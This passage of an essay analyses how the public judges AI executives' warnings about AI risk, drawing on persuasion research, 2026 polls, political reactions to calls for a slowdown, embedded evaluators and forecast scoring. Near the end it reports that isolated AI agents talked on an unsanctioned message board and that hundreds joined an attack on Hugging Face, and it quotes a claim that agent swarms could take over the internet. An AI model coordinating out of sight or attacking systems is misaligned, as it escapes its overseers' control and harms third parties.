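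These cases concern bias and privacy, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they could not measure how often partisanship defeated a bill. But their account fits the national polls well. Americans agree that AI is dangerous when asked in general terms, but divide when the question involves the environment or the powers of government. Loss of human control has no long partisan history, which may be why Harris and Trump voters are closer on it than Democrats and Republicans are on AI and the environment. The proposed remedies do have a long partisan history. When Fox News (2026) asked about regulating AI in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public. But when asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries, six in ten Democrats said yes and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

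## Whether it matters who gives the warning

Voters judge a speaker by what he stands to gain as well as by his party. In the best-known experiment on this, in 1966, the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams presented people with a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* recounts that he was very persuasive. People normally have little reason to trust a criminal, but stronger law enforcement would make his life harder, so nobody could attribute his argument to self-interest.

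*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists this study among nine with broadly similar results, the earliest from 1942. Listeners generally rated speakers who argued against the position expected of them as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. The effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about.

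Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tried to explain the effect in 1978. Their participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. A rapid change might put the company in financial trouble, and a gradual one might pollute the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. Some participants read that he had past ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmental interests. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

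When participants read that the lawyer had an environmental past, they thought he was sincere but that his background had skewed his view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When they read that he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was insincere and telling the audience what it wanted to hear, which Wood calls a reporting bias. Both suspicions made him less persuasive. He was more persuasive when his speech went against his background or his audience, because the only good reason participants could then see for it was that the facts supported him.

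### What the theory predicts for an AI executive

This is hard to apply to an AI executive who warns about AI, such as Amodei, because people disagree about which way his interests push him. Someone who assumes that AI companies want calm customers and light regulation should find the warning unusually convincing, because it goes against his interests. Someone who thinks fear sells AI will expect him to give such warnings and should consider him insincere. Someone who thinks he has spent years among people who fear AI and has absorbed their outlook should consider him sincere but mistaken.

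The last two listeners both dismiss the warning, but different evidence would change their minds. The one who suspects a sales pitch might accept that Amodei is sincere after Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. That decision should not sway the one who suspects a slant, who never doubted Amodei's sincerity and needs to hear the same warning from someone outside his circle.

The audience should matter too. If the 1978 result applies to AI, Amodei's call for a slowdown will sound more sincere when he addresses investors who want rapid development than when he addresses senators who already want to regulate AI companies.

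Wood suspected that the advantage of taking an unexpected position has a limit. According to an older theory by Sherif and Hovland, people compare a message with what they already think and reject it if it is too far from their own view. Wood therefore predicted that listeners would treat a very extreme message as biased whatever they knew about the speaker. If so, the messenger hardly matters to people who regard chatbots as autocomplete, at least when the message is that AI might kill everyone. They might still listen to an executive who admitted that his company's agents had broken into another company.

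A speaker's suspected bias can matter more when he is an expert. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) had people judge the value of used cars using estimates from someone who had examined the cars. This person's expertise varied, and he was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. His friendship with the buyer or seller affected people's judgments more when he was an expert. The results fitted a model in which people correct a biased estimate rather than discard it, for example by lowering a figure that comes from the seller's friend.

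The same correction would work on a warning about AI. Suppose a woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% hears an executive put it at 25%. She assumes he is exaggerating and marks his figure down to 10%. If she gives the 10% any weight, she still ends up more worried than before.

How much people care about a subject also affects how much they rely on the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. People who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more when they got six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. People who did not expect to discuss it responded more to the speaker.

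For most of the public, AI has been the second kind of topic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. By September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Chaiken's result suggests that Altman's personality will matter less as more people feel that AI affects them, though following the news involves people less than preparing for a discussion does.

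Distrust of a speaker may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but came to accept it over time as they stopped connecting it with its source. Someone who laughs at a warning because it comes from Altman may remember the warning a month later but forget who gave it. The news makes the source harder to forget by repeating his name with his claims.

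### Whether the public believes the executives

Most Americans do not seem to think AI executives are faking their concern. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 26% of the more than 2,000 adults in Politico's September 2026 poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore calls these skeptics a loud minority and concludes that the public largely believes what AI leaders say.

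That conclusion goes a little too far. The other 74% may include people who were unsure, or who think the executives are sincere but wrong. People can also believe in the danger for reasons unrelated to executives, such as films or the break-in at Hugging Face. The poll is better evidence that only a minority see the warnings as a sales pitch than that most people trust the executives who give them.

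The same poll suggests that some people suspect the executives' motives but still take the danger seriously. Only 22% of adults said that AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none. Even if all of them thought the warnings were a stunt, another 4% of adults thought so too without rating the risk that low. The real figure is probably higher, since some people who see no danger must think the executives are honestly mistaken. But 4 points is close to the poll's sampling error, and some of these people may have had no opinion about the danger.

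Americans are much harsher about the companies' conduct. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times reported that many respondents doubted the companies could regulate themselves, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Of the respondents, 55% thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

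If the two polls surveyed similar populations, at least 47% of Americans would worry that the companies are doing too little and also not call their warnings a marketing stunt. Groups of 73% and 74% must overlap by at least that much.

People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to deal with the danger. If the manager of a chemical plant tells the town that a storage tank might burst, residents can believe him, since he is in a position to know and gains little by inventing the danger, and still want him fired for letting the tank get into that state. If pollsters ask only whether residents "trust" the manager, few will say yes, and a careless reader may conclude that the town thinks the tank is safe.

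The Reuters/Ipsos question is about how companies handle AI's dangers, but it also presupposes some danger, since people who think AI is harmless have no reason to worry that companies are failing to prevent harm. In this case, distrust of the companies is part of being afraid. Amodei has even made such distrust part of his message, since anyone who believes his claim that the industry lied about the dangers has to think less of the industry.

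Other polls on trust are also about companies' conduct. In the five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind when building their models, and 33% thought they did. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so the fall may have little to do with AI developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

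### Do people who distrust the companies fear AI more?

If people denied AI's dangers because they did not want to agree with technology leaders, those who distrusted AI companies most should see the least risk. The best evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses this survey to study how trust, perceived risk and support for regulation are related.

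The study measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations. It measured trust in the industry with three questions: how much people trusted the companies, whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.

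People who trusted AI companies more saw less risk. The correlation was −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. In the public as a whole, distrust of AI companies goes with more fear of AI, which is the opposite of what the denial account predicts. The account could still be right about a smaller group, such as writers for left-wing magazines, because a correlation of this size is compatible with many people distrusting the companies and also thinking AI is harmless.

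Part of the correlation comes from the wording. Someone who says that an AI's creators cannot control all its future versions expresses distrust of the industry but also describes the danger of losing control of AI, and so will naturally score high on perceived risk. The four risk statements also mix extinction with everyday harm, so the correlation doesn't show how distrust relates to fear of extinction in particular. On average, people agreed least with the statement about extinction (3.9 out of 7) and most with the one about future generations (5.1).

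People who think AI companies are reckless may expect more accidents, and people who already fear AI may think worse of anyone who builds it. A general attitude to AI could also produce both the distrust and the fear, and the published correlations give some support to this explanation. People who trusted the companies also tended to trust chatbots, robots and other AI technologies, with a correlation of 0.67, and people who trusted the technologies saw less risk. These figures imply that among people with equal trust in the technologies, the correlation between trust in companies and perceived risk would shrink from −0.39 to about −0.15. Much of what looks like an opinion of the companies may therefore be an opinion of the technologies. But people might also trust the technologies because they trust the companies, in which case this adjustment removes part of the effect of trusting the companies.

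Bullock and colleagues also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI, including AI smarter than humans. They compared people of similar age, politics and other characteristics who had the same trust in government and in AI technologies. When trust in the companies was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), support for a slowdown was 0.27 standard deviations lower and support for bans was 0.11 lower. Among people who also saw the same amount of risk, the first figure fell to 0.14 and the second was no longer distinguishable from zero.

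They suggest that trust in companies may affect support for bans mainly by changing how much risk people see. This is plausible, but their analysis assumes that trust comes first, and they acknowledge that they could not test causation with these data. Someone who wanted a ban for religious reasons, for example, might answer the questions about trust and danger in a way that justified it.

By contrast, people who trusted government more supported both slowdowns and bans more strongly. That makes sense, since someone has to enforce a ban. It also means that general distrust of institutions would not necessarily help the cause of AI safety.

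Polls repeated over time have the same weakness. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Either change could have caused the other, and a bad year for graduates looking for work could have caused both.

### Experiments that change the speaker

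Experimenters can establish the direction of causation by giving people the same message from different speakers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, for instance by making buildings more efficient. Others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Half of each group was told the message came from a scientist, and the other half that it came from a journalist. A control group read nothing.

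Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. The good news raised the rating by about 21 points and the bad news lowered it by about 29, a difference of 50 points. It made almost no difference who delivered the news. The bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist, and for the good news the two effects differed by less than half a point.

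Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a significant difference only to how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With so many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

The messenger may still matter when readers suspect a speaker's motives. Most readers have no reason to think that either a scientist or a journalist profits from bad news about AI's use of electricity, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. The theory of Eagly, Wood and Chaiken predicts little difference between two speakers whom nobody suspects. A fairer test would have added an AI company, which gains from the good news and loses from the bad. However, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating, by Hafner and colleagues, that varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was. It also found that the messenger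 made no difference and the content of the message did.

People who read the negative message about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. A warning about electricity can apparently make people a little more afraid of AI as a whole, even though it contains no evidence about other dangers.

*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that comes closer to testing whether it matters who gives the warning. In April 2026, 635 adults each had to look at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer, or an AI. Half the posts described what Zhang calls visible risks, and half described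 invisible ones. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science both before and after seeing the post.

This design improves on Brodeur's by including an AI company and by measuring belief in the information separately from fear, so it could detect people who find a company's warning credible without becoming more afraid. Zhang's description of the data covers the design and measures but not the findings, so it is useful mainly as a model for other researchers. They would need a larger sample, because dividing 635 people among six sources leaves about 106 for each, enough to reliably detect only a fairly large difference between two speakers (roughly 0.4 standard deviations). They would also need to repeat the study outside China, because the Chinese public has more confidence in its government's ability to regulate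 AI than the American public does.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes blocking state AI laws, tested statements by famous people in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. Fewer, 44%, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people and installs a rich elite. Agreement was 38% for Sam Altman's hope that AI will speed up science, 35% for David Sacks's call to cut red tape, and 32% for Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation.

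The figures for the pope and the billionaires don't show who is persuasive, because Toscano and Stone removed the names so that respondents would react only to the words. The words differed in almost every way. Few people will object to moral discernment, while agreeing with Andreessen means accepting that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created. Altman's statement was a promise, and none of the statements warned of extinction or loss of control.

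Repeating the survey with the speakers' names shown to a random half of respondents would test whether the messenger affects agreement. If 38% of those who didn't see Altman's name agreed with his sentence, and 30% of those who saw it did, the 8-point difference would be the effect of naming him. The same comparison would show whether Democrats are less likely to agree that AI enriches a powerful elite when they know that a Republican senator said it.

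### How much the message matters by itself

Campaigners have mostly tested what to say rather than who should say it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Having to pick a least compelling message each time stops people from rating every message highly.

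Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk lost more often than they won. Existential risk came last overall but, contrary to the paper's summary, not in every group. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could sharply lower a theme's score. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have broken even. The low score for existential risk could also depend partly on the three sentences the researchers happened to write.

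The researchers attribute the result to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced, but they did not test any of these explanations. The result would fit equally well with Wood's suggestion that people reject messages too far from their own opinion, or with the possibility that people care more about losing a job next year than about a disaster that may never happen.

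In this comparison, people chose the message they found more compelling, so someone could choose the one about jobs over the one about extinction while still thinking that extinction is quite likely. Eleven months later, about two-thirds of Americans told Politico that there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. The doomsday headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also made people slightly more inclined to believe in existential harm. Talk of extinction seems able to change what people believe without giving them much reason to act.

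The ranking of the themes might also depend on who is speaking. A message about children's safety probably sounds much the same from a teacher as from a senator. Most people cannot check a claim about extinction, so they have more reason to ask who is making it. If the speaker matters for any theme, it should matter for extinction, which came last, but a test of unsigned messages cannot detect that effect.

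### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments compares how people respond to the same warning about losing control of AI when it comes from an executive and when it comes from someone with nothing to sell. Experimenters could use the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so experimenters could truthfully attribute the same words to any of the four.

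Some participants would read the sentence with Altman's name, some with Amodei's, some with Hinton's or Bengio's, and some with no name. A control group would read nothing. Another group would read one of Altman's hopeful statements about AI, to test whether his name makes people doubt everything he says or only his warnings. Everyone would then estimate the danger. Those who had read a statement would also say whether they thought the speaker was sincere and knew the subject, and why they thought he had made the statement.

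As in the experiment for separating bias from distrust, participants would first say how much they liked each speaker. They would also say whether they think AI companies gain or lose when the public is frightened. If Altman's name weakened the warning even among people who dislike him but think fear hurts his company, the reason could not be that they suspect a sales pitch, though they might still think he is a poor judge of the danger.

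Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two speakers would require about 1,600 participants per group, or about 11,000 across the seven groups.

The experimenters should also question everyone again a month later, without repeating the names. If people forget the source of a warning as quickly as Hovland and Weiss found, an experiment that ends after ten minutes will exaggerate how much Altman's name matters.

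## How distrust has affected the politics of AI safety

In September 2026, a researcher who had just quit, rival executives and a socialist senator gave Americans much the same warning about losing control of AI, and the president denied it. These events show whom each speaker chose to believe and why, but they cannot show how much any speaker persuaded the public, because they were not an experiment.

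### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon expected people to call his warning advertising. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in his September 8 resignation posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He gave up those shares but gained fame, as his posts drew more than 125 million views.

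Coxon also volunteered facts that weakened his story. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to win would make it cut corners later. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. These admissions make him more believable about what his colleagues think, though they don't show that his colleagues are right.

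Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the company. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He worried about superintelligence built by self-improving AI and considered the risk from present models low. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people intend. An employee who says this in public is speaking against his employer's interest more clearly than an executive who calls for caution.

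In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. Each company would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

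Altman, who had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April, wrote "I agree with Dario" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The same day he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling a sale "ill-advised" given safety concerns. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but committed to less. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centers, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes.

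Rivals usually gain by calling each other's warnings a trick, so their agreement is some evidence that the worry is real. But a slowdown that binds everyone would also protect the leading companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings of Amodei's essay ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the investor Steve Eisman accused AI executives of trying to "manufacture a crisis."

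On the left, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that nobody can really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should take their warnings about the danger seriously (quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). These positions are compatible, since someone already convinced of the danger by incidents like the one at Hugging Face can agree with the billionaires without relying on their word.

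### Trump's rejection and Sanders's bill

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay, so he was not simply reacting to the executives' call. On September 13 he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins." The next day he asked on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes the post.

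Trump thus treated the fact that the executives' warnings went against their own interests as a reason for suspicion. His argument works only if the executives have a hidden motive strong enough to outweigh bankruptcy, but in that post he blamed only unnamed "Destructive Forces." He also compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and to what he calls the global warming scam, and accused Democrats of promoting them, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. That gave Republicans a party cue to distrust the warnings, even though the call for a slowdown had come from business.

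Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made a more careful version of the argument. He said Americans had seen this movie before, with the media predicting that everyone would be dead in ten years. It is fair to judge a warning by the track record of the people giving it, but Johnson cited a general history of alarm instead.

The New Republic attributes Trump's view to his financial interests, citing his millions of dollars in shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies investing in AI. The shares are a reason for suspicion, but a small part of a fortune the magazine puts at $6.5 billion. Trump's stated reasons, economic growth and the race with China, would lead many people who own no such shares to the same position.

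Bernie Sanders announced his bill on September 3, before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it in full on September 23 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve, a punishment the bill calls the "corporate death penalty," according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

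Sanders distrusts technology leaders, yet he built his case partly on their words. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he quoted Amodei calling AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control," and argued that society should not let companies go further if their own leaders admit to losing control. But he did not believe the companies' promises. His office complained that they had said they would pause if safety fell behind, then done nothing meaningful about it. It is consistent to believe a distrusted source's admissions but not its promises, because admitting a loss of control invites regulation, while promising caution helps to avoid it.

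Sanders also recruited employees of the AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

Sanders's bill might make some company statements more believable. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said its new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the bill became law, a company that made such a claim to impress investors would risk prosecution.

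### What Sanders and Bannon could agree on

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15. The Future of Life Institute organized it, and its 33 principles, such as keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, were broad enough that the two men could appear there without trusting each other. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people heard them. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers," which let him accept the danger without joining a movement he dislikes.

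Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon fear AI for different reasons. Sanders cites scientists, and in February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. Bannon has said that AI's builders are "summoning the demon," and in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* he asks whether "the tech bros" or the American people will run the country. Neither had to accept the other's reasons, and both could attack billionaires without risking their standing with their own supporters.

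Shared distrust of technology leaders therefore helped to start the alliance. A conservative who helped Glenn Beck write a book described a similar experience in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* (December 2025). After years of fighting Sanders's health and climate plans, he was surprised to agree with him about lost jobs, privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. He expected to disagree about solutions, but Sanders's article had offered none beyond saying that Congress must act, which made it easy for an opponent of regulation to agree. Nine months later, Sanders was proposing a new cabinet department.

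Sanders and Bannon are both hostile to Altman and Amodei, but they still disagree about policy, most clearly on China. Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. Bannon wants to expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

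Distrust of the companies also makes some remedies harder to accept. Amodei says competing companies may need legal permission to coordinate limits. Bannon already accuses the companies of trying to build a cartel, and he would see an antitrust waiver as permission to form one. Giving the power to government instead requires trusting whoever runs it, and many Democrats who want a Department of Artificial Intelligence would not want Trump to choose its head. An outright ban leaves the companies less discretion, which may be why it appeals to people who trust neither their political opponents nor the industry.

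Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favor of causes with wider appeal, such as child safety or data centers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts his view with that of Alex McCoy of Humans First, who says that Congress will act for whichever groups organize, so people worried about extinction need allies. The AI bill the House was due to vote on that week gives some support to Leicht's concern, since it dealt with electricity costs from data centers. But Sanders, the politician most hostile to AI billionaires, put superintelligence at the center of his own bill.

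Anger at AI executives is a poor substitute for concern about the dangers of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April, many people online cheered, while AI safety groups condemned the attack. A movement that uses this anger to recruit people may attract members who care little about how AI is tested.

### Why public support has not become federal law

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. In June, before the September warnings, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans already backed a formal government review of the most advanced models prior to release, according to an AI Policy Institute poll described in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* in the Star-Telegram.

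Some accounts exaggerate what voters want. Wilkins writes that most people would "pull the plug on the whole AI buildout," but the Politico question cited as evidence asked what people would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. In that scenario, 62% said they would stop, and a surprising 38% would carry on. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

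The federal government has not gone even that far. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and the autumn's debate produced voluntary principles. Disbelief in the warnings among a few officials is probably a bigger obstacle to stricter rules than disbelief among the public. Most voters do not oppose such rules, but a president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

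Competition with China is the reason Republican leaders give most often. Johnson told CNN that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. This argument can persuade people who fully accept the danger, and Amodei himself wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips during any slowdown. According to Alberto, China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That may be reactive devaluation, but Amodei's support for chip restrictions gives Chinese readers a real reason to be suspicious.

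In a video reported by Common Dreams, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, said that technology investors had backed Trump in return for being allowed to do as they like on AI. Industry super PACs give members of Congress a reason to fear supporting regulation. But in September Trump rejected a request from the heads of three leading AI companies, so he does not simply do what the industry asks. Van Hollen's theory explains the behavior of investors who oppose regulation better than it explains Amodei's.

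Timing also mattered, because Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill less than six weeks before the midterm elections, in a Republican-controlled Congress. But *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by ExecutiveGov, reports that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders earlier in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. The short autumn session can explain why those bills stalled that month, but not why Congress had passed so little AI legislation in the years since ChatGPT's release.

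California's legislators heard the same warnings from the same executives and still passed laws on AI safety, which suggests that distrust of the industry need not prevent legislation and may encourage it. But Democrats control California's government, and a state does not conduct foreign policy. Opposition from the president and House leaders, together with the argument about China, therefore explains the lack of a federal law better than public distrust does. It is harder to say how much lobbying contributed to that opposition.

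The November midterms did little to settle whether AI is a party issue. The Democrats won, but the president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were also judging Trump on other issues. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), but candidates did not divide neatly by party on AI. The Republican Mike Rogers, for example, had called for a slowdown in Michigan. To isolate AI's effect on the vote, researchers would have to compare same-party candidates in similar districts who took different positions on AI.

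Local ballot measures are a clearer test of public opinion because voters decide a single issue. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers. The result shows that they opposed having data centers nearby, which people can do without fearing superintelligence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could let people believe a company's statements without trusting its executives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff members employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*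 (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work jointly with them, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that such access can be useful. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings embarrass OpenAI, and people can accept them without trusting Altman. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so a harder test will come when an evaluator finds something serious that the public does not know about.

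The main objection is that evaluators depend on the companies for access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Amodei has called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and a law could also stop a company from choosing or dismissing its evaluators. Until such a law exists, readers can watch how much a company redacts and whether it renews access after a harsh report.

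Evaluators also come from a small community that some people already distrust. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted in Transformer, criticized AI safety's closeness to industry by imagining that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. David Sacks would probably regard METR as part of the network he attacks. Adding evaluators from outside that network, such as university security researchers or government testers, would help reduce this distrust. No study has yet shown that embedded evaluators make the public more willing to believe a company's warnings.

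### Forecasts that can be scored

Evaluators can check a company's past conduct, but the most serious warnings are about the future. People could judge forecasters by their results if each published forecast named an event, a date and a probability. Most of September's warnings did not include all three. Amodei, for example, said only that a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet, a claim that would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened.

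The wording of an earlier prediction left room for dispute about whether it came true. At Davos, Amodei said that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of what software engineers do "end to end." AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, which seems to confirm the prediction, but a critic can call it a failure because engineers there still direct and review the work.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Amodei gave a 30% chance that AI agents would seize a million computers by a certain date, and a skeptic gave 5%. If no such seizure happened by then, Amodei would score 0.09 and the skeptic 0.0025. If it did, they would score 0.49 and about 0.90. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better,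 but over many questions an executive who exaggerates to sell AI would build up a bad record. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

There is little evidence that a good track record can change minds. The forecasters' record helped change Dylan Matthews's mind, but he is one person and already thought well of them.

Scoring forecasts cannot settle the dispute about extinction. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, a reader who had thought them equally likely to be right should favor the skeptic by only about 53% to 47%, because Hubinger gave survival a 90% chance and the skeptic gave it 99.9%. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as how much AI research AI does without human help,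 would be more informative, though a person can predict those steps well and still be wrong about what they lead to.

### Messengers from the skeptics' own side

People who reject a warning because it comes from an opponent may listen to an ally instead. Beck's co-author, for example, could reach conservatives who would ignore Sanders, and Greer could reach progressives who would ignore Amodei. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains existential risk to the public, told Transformer that the AI safety movement needs an "army of surrogates who are regular people" talking to their own communities.

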